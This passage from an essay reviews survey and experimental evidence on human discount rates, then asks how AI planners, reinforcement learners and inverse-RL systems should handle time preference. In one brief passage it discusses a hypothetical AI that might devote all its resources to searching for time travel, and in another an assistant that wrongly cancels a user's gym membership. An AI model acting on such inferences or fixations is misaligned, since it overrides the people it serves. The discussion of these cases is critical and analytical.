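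Some answers are hard to explain with any discount rate. In Washington, about 44 per cent of people chose to save lives now whether the alternative was saving 1,000 lives in fifty years or 15,000. Someone who prefers saving 100 lives now to saving 15,000 in fifty years has a rate of at least 10.5 per cent if she takes the numbers at face value, but many people didn't. When interviewers asked the Marylanders who had twice chosen the present why, 47 per cent said that future lives would be saved some other way. They chose the present because they didn't think anyone would die later as a result, not because they gave future lives less weight.

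Cropper and colleagues repeated the calculations without these respondents, and the average rate was still 6.5 per cent for 25 years and 2.7 per cent for 100. But the remaining respondents may have had milder doubts of the same kind. Suppose a woman cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, but thinks there is only a one-in-seven chance that lives in 25 years will depend on the programme. She will treat seven lives then as equal to one now and appear to have a rate of 8 per cent. If she puts the chance at one in nineteen for lives a century away, she will appear to have a rate of 3 per cent. Her answers would match the surveys' averages at both dates, although she doesn't discount lives.

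Personal benefit may also have mattered. Older people had higher rates, perhaps because they expected to be dead before programme B saved anyone. Income and education made no difference, whereas in studies of money, poorer people usually have higher rates. This suggests that being short of cash, an important influence on choices about money, has little effect on choices about other people's lives.

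A much later survey found the same preference for earlier benefits. In *Policy Discounting Across and Beyond the Lifespan*, 2,405 people in the UK chose between pairs of life-saving policies in April 2023. The policies differed in cost, number of lives saved, policy area and the date of the benefits, but the government would pay for all of them immediately. People without children chose a policy 57 per cent of the time if its benefits came in their lifetime, 49 per cent if they came shortly after their death and 41 per cent if they came long after. The figures for parents were almost the same.

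Support fell no faster at the end of a respondent's life than after it, so self-interest cannot fully explain the decline. But these percentages do not give a yearly discount rate, and people may again have doubted that distant benefits would arrive.

### Other questions about the same lives

*Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (Frederick, 2003) tested whether the public's apparent discounting of future lives depended on the question. Frederick gave 401 respondents different versions of a survey about saving lives at different dates. Discount rates varied widely between versions, and many versions showed no preference for present generations over future ones.

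His explanation is that each way of asking brings some considerations to mind and keeps others out. People choosing between two government programmes are prompted to think about whether the later one will work or be needed. An impartial person asked which of two certain deaths is worse would have no reason to favour the earlier life.

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, it takes nineteen lives a century from now to equal one life today, and at zero it takes one. A government that wanted to follow public opinion could arrive at either figure, depending on which survey question it used. Neither survey can settle the moral question of whether future people's lives ought to count for less.

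Some questions allow answers that no discount rate can represent. Guyse and colleagues asked 101 American students to rate three ways of saving 24 lives over three years: all in the first year, all in the last, or eight a year. A person who discounts lives at a positive rate should rate saving them all in the first year highest. A person with a negative rate should prefer the last year, and a person with a rate of zero should rate all three equally.

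Someone who discounts lives by a yearly factor D should never rate the even plan above both of the others. Saving 24 people in the first year is worth 24, saving them in the last year is worth 24D², and saving 8 each year is worth 8 + 8D + 8D². The even plan's value is the average of 24, 24D and 24D², so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is always 24 or 24D². But the students preferred to spread the lives evenly. They may have wanted to treat each year's victims fairly, which is a concern about distribution rather than delay.

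Cropper's question offered no even plan, so the same student could not have expressed this preference, and their answer would have been converted into a discount rate. The rating task also influences answers, though, because the students compared all three plans side by side, and an even split looks like a sensible compromise between two extremes.

### Comparing 927 estimates

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies. It can include far more goods and procedures than one experiment, but the studies differ in their participants, amounts and delays. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 studies published in academic journals. Nearly all the studies were experiments, and 87 per cent of the estimates concerned money.

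The average discount rate was 80 per cent a year and the median was 37 per cent. The researchers suspected that selective reporting had inflated the average. Suppose the true rate is 30 per cent and a small experiment can easily produce an estimate of −40 or 100 per cent by chance. If researchers discard the −40 as absurd and publish the 100, the published average will be too high.

One sign of this is that less precise estimates tend to be higher, as they were here. When Matousek and colleagues kept only the estimates with enough statistical power and gave more weight to the most precise, the average fell to 33 per cent. They prefer this figure, though their other methods gave results from 15 to 63 per cent. They also acknowledge a more innocent explanation. Many experiments never offer a choice that could reveal a negative rate, so low estimates may be missing because the experiments could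 not have produced them.

They then looked at 22 features of the studies that might explain why the rates differed. With so many, they couldn't be sure which belonged in the analysis, so they considered many combinations and gave more weight to those that fitted the data best. One feature was the standard error, a measure of how imprecise each estimate is, which they included to allow for selective reporting. They also repeated the analysis without it. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds to the yearly rate.

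| Feature | With standard error | Without standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Health instead of money | +34.5 | +11.0 |
| Other goods instead of money | +44.1 | +3.1 |
| Matching instead of choosing | +1.7 | +33.5 |
| Real instead of hypothetical rewards | −0.5 | +16.6 |
| Losses instead of gains | −14.8 | −40.9 |

The type of good has a large effect on the rate in the first column and matching has little, while the second column shows nearly the reverse. Matousek and colleagues prefer the first column because it accounts for selective reporting, and leaving that out could distort the other estimates. But a study's standard error may depend on the procedure. In a matching task, a few people can write down enormous sums, which raises both the average rate and the standard error. Controlling for the standard error could then remove part of the effect of matching.

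Even in the first column, the small figure for matching does not show that the procedure is unimportant, because it is an average, like those in group B. Matching gave about half the rate of a fixed list in one of the two studies by Hardisty and colleagues and about twice the rate in the other, and these effects would partly cancel out in a meta-analysis. Matousek and colleagues also did not record the range of offers on each list or which number people had to fill in, both of which can change the rate considerably.

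Rates also varied with who answered the questions. Students had rates 88 points higher than other people outside the laboratory, but only about 12 points higher in laboratory experiments. Rates were more than 300 points higher in Africa than in Europe, though only two studies took place in Africa. Because participants differed this much, comparing money in one study with health in another gives only weak evidence about whether the rate depends on the good.

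### The share due to procedure

Matousek and colleagues write that experimental design seems to be the main cause of the differences between estimates. An earlier version of *Individual Discount Rates*, based on 434 estimates from 27 studies, came to a similar conclusion. In the later version, the researchers count the good as part of the design, together with the procedure and the difference between gains and losses, so their conclusion does not necessarily mean that most of the spread comes from procedure.

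None of these studies reports what share of the variation comes from the procedure and what share from the good. Those shares would also depend on which goods and procedures the researchers included, and how often. In the invented group A, the good accounts for 20 per cent of the variation when half of the rates concern money. If 87 per cent of them concerned money, as in the meta-analysis, the good would account for only 10 per cent, even with the same people giving the same answers.

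We can still compare how far the rate moves when researchers change one thing at a time. In Hardisty and Weber's second study, changing the good moved the average rate for gains from 45 to 77 per cent, a factor of 1.7. Changing a gain of money into a loss reduced the rate by a factor of eight. For money, switching between matching and a fixed list changed the median rate by a factor of about two. In Frederick and Read's questions about a thirty-year delay, it changed by a factor of seven. For lives, changing the question moved the rate from several per cent to zero.

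On present evidence, the way of asking can affect the rate at least as much as the good does, and rates for gains and losses probably differ more than rates for most goods. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of procedure, because researchers who study procedures often look for questions that will produce striking differences, whereas Hardisty and Weber made their goods as similar as they could. They point out that real environmental problems usually last longer, affect more people and raise ethical questions that their scenarios left out.

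The effects may not simply add up, either. Guyse and colleagues mention a 2011 study by Guyse and Simon in which the same people valued money by rating sequences and by matching. The two procedures agreed better for gains in the fairly distant future than for future losses. If the effect of the procedure depends on whether people gain or lose, it may also depend on whether they are valuing money, health or lives. If so, a researcher could not correct a rate for health by applying an adjustment measured with money.

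## Whether an AI should plan by the rates people reveal

An AI that manages someone's savings, or helps a government choose between flood defences, has to compare earlier benefits with later ones. The obvious policy is to copy the people it works for. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI acting for people should weigh the future as they do.
2. People have a time preference.
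3. Measurement reveals it.
4. A planner can combine different people's preferences into one.
5. So the AI should use the measured rate.

The fourth premise is unnecessary for an AI that works for only one person. The first premise covers two cases that need separate treatment, one where the future at stake is the person's own and one where it is somebody else's.

### A person's own future

Suppose a woman of 40 asks an AI to plan her savings. She understands the sums and trusts her bank, but she cares less about her well-being at 70 than her well-being now. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, would have called this a mistake, because he thought a rational person gives equal weight to every part of her life, except where the later part is less certain.

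The usual reply is that the preference is hers and an adviser should not overrule it. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) puts this in terms of preference utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more it satisfies people's preferences. On that view, a planner counts the preference however irrational it looks, just as it would count caring about a basketball team, which is no easier to justify. Broome describes a similar attitude among economists, many of whom would say that people should be free to choose their own aims and that a public authority should use the values people attach to things, whatever their aims.

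But the woman will have preferences at 70 too, and she may well wish she had saved more. If satisfying preferences is what matters, the AI has to count her later preferences too, so it can't simply adopt the rate she has at 40. Even if the final decision is hers to make at 40, a good adviser could still point out what she would have to give up later.

A different defence of discounting appeals to personal identity. At 70, the woman will share fewer memories, plans and traits with her present self than she will at 41, so in a sense less of her will be around to enjoy the money. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification for discounting, but argues that the standard version fails. In that version, she has two reasons to care about her later self. One is connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories, which weaken over time. The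 other is continuity, an unbroken chain of such links from one year to the next, which need not weaken. Ahmed argues that someone who cares for both reasons will discount in a way that other people can exploit.

Suppose, for example, that half of her concern rests on continuity and never fades, while the other half rests on connectedness and fades by 20 per cent a year. The weight she gives to well-being t years away is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^t. She is due $100 in ten years, and a trader offers her $105 in eleven years instead (a dollar again counts as a unit of well-being). Today she wants only 2 per cent more for waiting that extra year, so she pays a small fee to swap. When the tenth year arrives, she wants 11 per cent more for waiting a year, so she pays another fee to swap back. She ends up with her original $100, less two fees. An AI that copied her discount function would make the same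 losing trades unless it also held her to her earlier plans.

An AI therefore has good reason to defer to people's considered views about their own later lives, though some of those views will lead to plans they won't keep.

### Other people's futures

A person's right to neglect her own old age doesn't allow her to neglect other people's. Her choices are also poor evidence of how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, as an example from Broome shows. An hour's labour costs $10 and a bottle of wine costs $5, so everyone who trades at those prices values two bottles as much as an hour of leisure. A project that produces more than two bottles for each hour of work is worthwhile if the workers get the wine. But suppose it forces some people to work without pay and gives the wine to others. The prices don't show whether the drinkers gain more than the workers lose, because they reflect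 only how each person compares wine with leisure for herself.

People's discount rates show how they weigh their own benefits over time, but not how an AI should weigh benefits to different people. If a woman wants $105 next year in place of $100 now, an AI learns something about when to pay her, but not that a benefit to her should outweigh a slightly larger benefit to a child born in fifty years. Marginal Revolution makes the same distinction. Different generations are different people, so no one's preference can settle a trade between them, which removes one argument for discounting benefits to future generations.

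Sidgwick held that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives does not affect the value of her happiness. Ramsey called discounting well-being "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Derek Parfit compared it to discounting people's suffering for every mile between them and us, which nobody proposes. Broome assumes a zero rate in his article without arguing for it, and believes that most philosophers and many economists would agree.

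Parfit argued against discounting well-being largely by showing that the usual reasons for it justify adjusting for something other than time. If a later benefit is less likely to arrive, for example, a planner should adjust for the probability, not the date. An AI that estimates each plan's chance of success and also applies a discount rate because the future is uncertain counts the same uncertainty twice.

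Another argument for discounting is that people in the future may be richer than we are. Beard and Kaczmarek report Parfit's reply that some of them will be no better off, and that it would be wrong to discount those people's well-being because they were born at the same time as luckier ones. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree. A Victorian who made sacrifices for today's poor would have carried a heavier burden than a present-day billionaire who did the same, so they think it fair to leave most of that help to the rich of each period. This is a reasonable point about who should help, but it supports a yearly discount rate only while growth continues, and only as a rough average.

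Ramsey may have been less sure than his famous phrase suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage, in which he said he applied perspective to time as well as space. He wrote that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound discount was "almost nothing".

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from the living. Suppose people today could make a single sacrifice that would leave everyone slightly better off in every later year, for ever. At a zero rate, the later gains add up without limit, so any sacrifice would be worth making. At 1 per cent, they are worth 100 times one year's gain, and the living could refuse to give up more than that. Carson and Roth Tran observe in *Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions* that a zero rate implies that the present generation should live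 at subsistence level to invest for later ones, and that each later generation should do the same.

The demand is less severe if later generations are richer, because an extra pound does them less good. Parfit also argued, more directly, that if no generation has a duty to make enormous sacrifices, a planner can put a limit on sacrifices. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it reduces the weight of future people even when helping them would require very little sacrifice. At 1 per cent a year, preventing 100 deaths five centuries from now counts for less than preventing one today. A government that used this rate might not put a lasting warning sign on its buried nuclear waste.

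A parent can care more about her own child than about a stranger's without believing her child's life is worth more. In *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen asks whether generations may favour their nearer descendants in the same way, which he calls discounting for kinship. In a talk, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta*, he suggests Arrow may have been the first to raise the idea. He also quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who thought it the only ethical argument for a positive rate "that has some traction".

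Kinship is hard to use as an individual's reason for discounting the future, because most of the people alive in fifty years will be unrelated to any particular person alive now. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Mogensen grants that kinship gives an individual no reason to prefer strangers who live sooner to strangers who live later. He thinks the problem largely disappears when the whole world decides together, because the next generation are then the children of those deciding and later generations are their more distant descendants. He also concedes that distance in the family tree matters, not the number of years.

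If Mogensen is right, an AI that advises all of humanity could give somewhat more weight to the next generation than to the tenth. But the argument doesn't specify a discount rate. If concern halves with each generation of thirty years, the yearly rate is 2.3 per cent, and if it falls by a tenth, the rate is under 0.4 per cent. Parfit accepted that people may favour those close to them, but he thought that closeness doesn't permit anyone to inflict serious harm on strangers. He also thought that the weight of distant people should not keep shrinking towards nothing, as it does under any constant positive rate.

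There is also a democratic argument that a public planner works for citizens and should respect their views, even if it is wrong to discount later people's well-being. Beard and Kaczmarek find this reasoning in Ramsey, who kept δ in his formulas partly because social choices must take account of people's actual preferences.

A measured rate is usually not an opinion about policy. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish the rate at which a citizen discounts her own well-being from her opinion about how much society should do for later generations. Someone may spend her wages on payday and still want her government to protect the climate for centuries. To respect her opinion, an AI would have to ask for it, but in surveys about saving lives, people's answers varied with how the question was asked. The AI also can't ask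 the people with the most at stake, because they haven't been born.

### What inconsistent answers show

An AI can copy a person's time preference only if the person has one and the AI can identify it. Researchers get very different discount rates from the same people for the same trade-off when they change how they ask, and there are several possible explanations for this.

People may have no time preference until someone asks. If they then construct one from whatever reasons come to mind, the AI's choice of question determines their answer. Frederick and Read's two questions about a thirty-year delay gave rates of 16.6 and 2.3 per cent. At the higher rate, an AI would advise against almost any pension; at the lower, it would recommend saving a lot. Either way, it could truthfully claim to be following the client's wishes. If the client has no preference beforehand, the AI shouldn't plan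 by a rate. It could describe a few complete plans, with the income each would leave her at 50, 70 and 90, and let her choose one.

People have some consistent preferences about time even though their measured discount rates vary. Almost anyone would take $100 today over $101 in ten years, and $1,000 next week over $100 now, however the question is asked. An AI could rely on the comparisons that come out the same way every time and treat the rest as undecided.

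Perhaps the client does have a preference and every procedure distorts it. If so, the AI should ask in several formats and combine the answers, but this works only if the errors tend to cancel out. If every format makes her think about cash and none makes her think about old age, the average will be wrong in the same direction as the individual answers.

The AI would also have to separate time preference from everything else that affects people's answers. Suppose a client's measured rate is 20 per cent only because she doubts later payments will arrive. An AI that knew her pension was safe and still used that rate would leave her short of money later, for no reason she would recognise.

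Or she may have several preferences that are equally her own. Asking more questions would then show how far they differ without bringing them closer together. An AI could work with the whole range of rates and recommend a plan only if it did better than the alternatives at every rate in the range. This is cautious, but a wide range leaves most choices undecided. At 2.3 per cent, $1,000 invested for thirty years has to return about $2,000 to be worthwhile, and at 16.6 per cent it has to return about $100,000. An investment that earns 5 per cent a year would return about $4,300. The AI could neither recommend nor reject it, and the same is true of most pension investments.

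A more promising approach is to show the client what her answers imply and let her revise them. Someone whose answers imply 16.6 per cent might change her mind on learning that, at that rate, she should spend nearly everything now and be poor at 70. Carson and Roth Tran recommend something similar for public policy when the same person shows different rates in different contexts. They favour Kopp and Portney's proposal to hold mock referendums on specific projects instead of searching for a rate. They mention a survey in which people would pay about 40 per cent less for a forest programme with effects in 150 years than for one with effects in 60, which corresponds to a rate below 1 per cent. In another survey, about ecosystem recovery times, the rate was around 2 per cent.

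Those rates are much lower than most rates for money. People may think of more relevant reasons when they consider a real forest, or they may barely notice whether the number is 60 or 150. Asking what they would pay for a programme also affects their answers. Reflection doesn't always remove the influence of the question. The Princeton students who compared two questions about the same dinners still gave answers that depended on the order. An AI that guides someone's reflection chooses the order, the examples and the tone, so it can influence that person far more than a printed questionnaire. It could at least change the order between conversations and point out when the person's answer changes as a result.

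Each of these interpretations probably fits some cases. Measured rates rank people in a moderately stable order, which would be surprising if they reflected nothing real. But the rates vary so much with the question asked that an AI could learn that one client is more impatient than another without learning whether her rate is 3 or 8 per cent.

### Combining people who disagree

Even if everyone had a definite rate, an AI working for a couple, a company or a country would still have to reconcile different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than he will, so the two have good reason to value their savings differently.

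Jackson and Yariv illustrate the problem with a couple called Constantine and Patience. His yearly discount factor is 0.5 and hers is 0.8 (the original example uses days, but the length of the period makes no difference). They add up what each option is worth to each of them, discounted at his or her own rate, and choose the larger total. Ten units of well-being now are worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in total. Fifteen units a year later are worth 7.5 to him and 12 to her, or 19.5, so they take the ten. If both options move a year further away, the ten units are worth 5 + 8 = 13 and the fifteen are worth 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35, so they plan to wait. After a year, they face the original choice and take the ten. Each of them discounts exponentially, so neither would reverse a plan this way when choosing alone.

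Their theorem extends this to every reasonable way of combining preferences. They require the collective ranking of plans to have two properties. If everyone prefers one plan to another, the group should too. And the ranking of two plans should not change when both move later by the same amount, or when both change in the same way in a period where they are identical. If people's discount factors differ at all, the only smooth rule with both properties follows the preferences of one person, whom Jackson and Yariv call a dictator, and ignores everyone else's.

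The reason is easiest to see when people differ only in patience and get the same well-being from the same consumption. A ranking that stays the same when every option is postponed equally has to use one constant discount factor. A rule that adds up consumption year by year and respects unanimous preferences amounts to a weighted sum of everyone's discounted well-being. The impatient members' weights in that sum shrink faster, so the group becomes more patient about more distant dates. The sum has a constant discount factor only if all the weight is on people with the same discount factor.

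If each person discounts exponentially and their annual discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at a delay of t years is 1/(1 + t), which is the simple hyperbolic function with α equal to 1. A researcher who pooled these people's answers in an experiment would find hyperbolic discounting, even though none of them discounts hyperbolically.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that, unless the choice of plans is very restricted, the voter with the middle discount rate doesn't always decide, and a majority can prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. An AI that followed such votes could keep switching plans without ever settling on one.

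### The same sum at 1 and 10 per cent

In this example, an AI gives equal weight to two people who live for centuries. Clara discounts at 1 per cent a year and Dan at 10 per cent.

| | 1 year | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's weight (1%) | 0.990 | 0.608 | 0.370 |
| Dan's weight (10%) | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| Average of the two weights | 0.950 | 0.308 | 0.185 |
| Yearly rate that gives this average | 5.3% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
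| Weight at 5.5%, the average of the two rates | 0.948 | 0.069 | 0.005 |

Over one year, the AI gets nearly the same result whether it averages the weights or the rates. Over a century, a benefit counts nearly forty times as much if the AI averages the weights instead of the rates. Dan gives so little weight to anything that far away that he adds almost nothing to the average weight.

The rate for each additional year falls even faster than the table suggests. It is 5.3 per cent for the first year, 1.1 per cent between years 50 and 51, and 1.0 per cent between years 100 and 101. If the AI can provide 100 units in year 50 or 103 in year 51, it will plan today to wait for the 103. If it still gives Clara and Dan equal weight when year 50 arrives, it will require 105.3 units to wait a year, so it will take the 100.

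Millner and Heal argue that this reversal is avoidable. Jackson and Yariv's conditions combine two separable requirements: that the planner be time-consistent, meaning it carries out its earlier plans, and that it be time-invariant, meaning it applies the same rule at every date, as though each day were the first. A group of people with different discount factors can't have both unless it follows a dictator, but it can have either one. To be time-consistent, the planner has to multiply each person's original weight by her discount factor once for every year that passes, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. By year 50, Clara's weight is 98.6 per cent and Dan's is 1.4 per cent, so the AI waits for the 103 units, as it planned.

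Millner and Heal defend this result, which may seem unfair to Dan, with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives them half each. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who came back ten years later would ignore why their savings were unequal and give Ada some of Bertha's. Most people would say Ada has had her share. On this view, Dan loses influence in year 50 because the plan already favoured him in the early years.

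The defence works less well across generations. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a country discovers oil, and in each period the citizens then alive decide how much to extract. An impatient citizen in fifty years will not have enjoyed the early spending, so she can't be held responsible for past excess. Millner and Heal expect that in practice each new generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh, though they don't claim that it should.

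Under the theorem, an AI can still serve several people consistently, but someone has to choose the starting date and the original weights. Even perfect measurements of everyone's rate wouldn't settle this, because each person would make the same choices under either rule.

Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners became more patient when both payments moved later, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that each planner made only one-off choices between fixed plans. To find out whether planners abandon their plans, an experimenter would have to pay the first instalment and then ask them to choose again.

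### Weitzman's declining rate

The table for Clara and Dan also describes a single planner who is unsure which rate is right. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered a government that doesn't know what return investments will earn in the distant future. Weitzman concluded that a planner should average the discount factors, not the rates, and that the resulting rate falls over time towards the lowest one possible. If the government thinks 1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely, a benefit in a century has an expected present value of 0.185. The benefit is worth about 5,000 times as much at 1 per cent as at 10, so the low rate accounts for almost all of the average. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate*, objects that this relies on the arbitrary assumption that one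 should invest in any project whose expected present value is positive.

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied the method to differences of opinion among economists. He asked them what rate to use for projects against climate change, and 2,160 answered, with rates from −3 to 27 per cent. According to *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014), the combined rate falls from 4 per cent for one year to 2.4 per cent for a century and 1.3 per cent for four centuries.

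Freeman and Groom point out that the right way to combine the answers depends on why the economists disagreed. If they had different ethical views, asking more of them would not resolve the disagreement, and a steeply declining rate is defensible, if contentious. If they were all forecasting the same future interest rate, each extra answer would reduce the uncertainty, and the combined rate would hardly fall. Even if the 2,160 answers contained no more information than twelve independent forecasts, the rate for four centuries would be 72 per cent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 per cent under Weitzman's method.

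An AI faces the same question about one person's conflicting answers. Suppose her answers, like those to Frederick and Read's questions, make a dollar in thirty years worth either 1 cent or 50 cents today. If both values are equally her own, the AI could average them to 25.5 cents, an annual discount rate of 4.7 per cent. If they are two poor measurements of one underlying value, the AI should keep asking, because more good questions would bring its estimate closer to that value.

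Averaging discount factors also gives a lot of influence to whoever has the lowest rate. If one of the 2,160 economists answered −3 per cent and the planner took the answer literally, it would make a benefit in four centuries count at least 75 times as much as the same benefit today. Freeman and Groom used only the positive answers to fit their curve. An AI that collected rates from the public would get many negative ones, often from people who want to get something unpleasant over with, and would need a reason for leaving them out. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers, and Freeman and Groom mention that several voting rules would select it. But if the planner used the median, the most patient people's views would have no special influence on the distant future.

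### Whether an AI would inherit a discount rate

People who hope to build AI from human values have argued online about whether such an AI would discount the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, accepts discounting for inflation, forgone investment returns and the risk of catastrophe, but rejects any discount rate on well-being itself. He compares discounting well-being to racial discrimination. He points out that if value falls by 5 per cent a year, saving one person from torture today outweighs saving 168 people from it in a century. By the same reasoning, he says, someone with that rate should be willing to burn alive more than 1.2 billion people today to save the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

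The example of Bruno is a problem only for people who value a life more the earlier it comes. Someone who cares less about lives further from the present, whether past or future, would give Bruno less weight than a person alive today. The comparison with torture in a century is harder to avoid, because anyone with a constant positive rate has to accept some version of it.

One critic replied that Yudkowsky had assumed what he needed to prove. A person can apply the same rule at every date, always giving lives a year away the same weight, and still give less weight to lives a century away. The critic is right that applying the same rule at every date doesn't require a discount rate of zero. The critic also thought it requires exponential discounting, but a quasi-hyperbolic discounter applies the same rule at every date too.

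Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman with a stranger argument, that an AI with a 5 per cent discount rate would value benefits in the distant past so highly that it might use all its resources to look for a way to travel back in time. Critics answered that an AI wouldn't search if it knew the search was hopeless, and that an AI with a zero rate would have just as strong a reason to look for an escape from a dying universe. In both cases, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs every ordinary goal. A positive discount rate protects against this problem for benefits in the far future but worsens it for benefits in the past.

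The dispute about inheritance concerns an AI that learns its values from people, perhaps by working out what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Yudkowsky's critic expected such an AI to discount because people do. Its designers would not have to set a rate, and the rate could change if people began to live longer. A designer who fixed the rate at zero would override human values as much as one who fixed it at 5 per cent.

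The opposing view is that people discount mostly as a means to other ends, because they grow old and die, predict badly and have little influence on distant events. An AI without these limits would discount less without being told to, but one with a human rate built in would keep discounting at that rate even when the reasons for it no longer applied. A supporter of this view compared building in a human rate to making a weather computer forecast less far ahead because most people don't think three months ahead.

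That comparison treats predicting the future as the same thing as caring about it. Even if a computer could predict a flood in 2100 exactly, its owners would still have to decide how much the flood matters. But the broader point is right about a large part of most measured rates, which reflects doubt, debt, inflation and expected income. An AI that learned only from people's choices would copy the effects of all these factors, but if it also learned the reasons behind the choices, it could drop each factor where it no longer applied.

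The real disagreement between the two sides is about whatever pure time preference would remain, including the pull of the immediate present. An AI should probably keep that preference if people would still endorse it after seeing what it leads to. The experiments on procedure don't settle whether they would, because participants give a rate but don't say whether they approve of it.

Even an AI that inherited people's discounting would not have a typical person's discount rate. If it averaged everyone's discount factors with equal weight, it would be impatient about next year but nearly as patient about the distant future as its most patient users. If it also reset the weights to equal each year, it would repeatedly plan future sacrifices and then postpone them.

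## The time preferences of AI systems

AI systems already make choices that imply a discount rate, though usually nobody has decided what the rate should be. A system can pick up a time preference from a setting in its training, what it infers about people's goals, or the human text it learned to imitate.

### The discount factor in training

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for some of them. The training procedure then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Designers usually have the procedure maximise a discounted sum,

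r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, like the one in Samuelson's model, except that it applies to each step of a task instead of each year. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and one 500 steps away has a weight below 0.01. All the weights together add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, the same total as counting the next hundred steps in full and ignoring everything later. Researchers therefore say that γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

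Suppose a warehouse robot can fetch a small parcel in 10 steps for a reward of 1, or a large one in 50 steps for a reward of 2. With γ = 0.99 these are worth 0.90 and 1.21, so training favours the large parcel. With γ = 0.9 they are worth 0.35 and 0.01, and training favours the small one.

We can't compare γ with a person's yearly discount rate without knowing how long a step lasts. If a step is a year, a γ of 0.99 is a rate of about 1 per cent a year. If a step is a day, the same γ is a rate of about 3,800 per cent a year.

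Designers often choose γ for practical reasons. In a task that never ends, an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite. A lower γ also makes it easier to work out which action earned a reward, because the sum then gives little weight to distant rewards, which mostly depend on other things.

The trained system may not have the time preference that γ describes. γ affects which behaviour training reinforces, but the finished system may never use it in a calculation. If both parcels had always been ten steps away, training with γ = 0.9 and with γ = 0.999 could have produced the same robot, and we could not tell from either value how it would treat a parcel a thousand steps away. A short horizon can also produce far-sighted behaviour if designers reward early signs of later success. A chess program with a horizon of five moves, rewarded for strong positions, may play as though it were preparing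 for an endgame forty moves later.

For language models, γ has even less to do with calendar time. Developers often set it to 1 and give a single reward for a whole response. If a model advises someone to start a pension, a rater can score the advice within seconds, even though the person advised won't benefit for thirty years. What the model learns to say about pensions therefore depends much more on raters' views of saving than on γ.

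### Inferring goals from inconsistent people

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward from people's behaviour instead of being given one by its designers. It looks for goals that would make a person's choices sensible. This requires an assumption about how the person discounts, usually that she does so exponentially.

Suppose Nora discounts hyperbolically, with an α of 1 per day. On Sunday she can book an exercise class for Wednesday evening, which will make her feel better on Thursday, a benefit worth 10 units. Otherwise she will watch television on Wednesday, which is worth 6. On Sunday the television is three days away and worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her, while the benefit of the class is four days away and worth 10/5 = 2, so she books. By Wednesday the television is worth 6 and the class only 10/2 = 5, so she stays home.

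No exponential discounter with stable goals would both book the class and then stay at home. If D is her daily discount factor, C the value of the class and T the value of the television, booking implies that D·C is greater than T, and staying at home implies that D·C is less than T. A learner that assumes exponential discounting has to treat one of her choices as a mistake or invent a goal that explains both, such as a fondness for booking classes. If it observes only her evenings and assumes that she barely discounts over a day, it will conclude that she values television more than the class, when she values the class two-thirds more than television. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might cancel her gym membership, and she would object if asked on any Sunday.

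Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed in 2016 that a learner's model of a person should allow for hyperbolic discounting, so that the learner can recognise when the person has broken a plan by giving in to temptation. A learner that knew Nora's α was 1, and that television was worth 6 to her, could infer from her two choices that the class was worth between 7.5 and 12. If it wrongly assumed an α of 0.5, it would infer a value between 7.2 and 9, a range that excludes the true value.

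Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later showed that when people don't discount exponentially, even unlimited observation of their behaviour is generally not enough to determine which plan would serve their goals best. Choosing the right α would therefore not fully solve the problem.

A learner that expects temptation can also make the opposite mistake. If Nora stayed at home because she was unusually tired, changing her plan was sensible, and an assistant that held her to it would act against her interests.

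### Imitating human text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some of that text describes what people did with their money, but it also includes financial advice, which usually favours waiting for a good return, as well as textbook exercises and descriptions of psychological questionnaires. A model trained on this mix may not discount as ordinary people do, and could instead learn to answer like a financial adviser or an economics student.

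*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of imitation going wrong. An earlier study by Kirby and colleagues had found that heroin patients discounted money about twice as steeply as a control group. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer as a heroin patient. The smaller version, Qwen3-4B, became more impatient, as expected. But when the larger one, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning before answering, it chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions and wrote about building better habits. In one case it chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had immediately.

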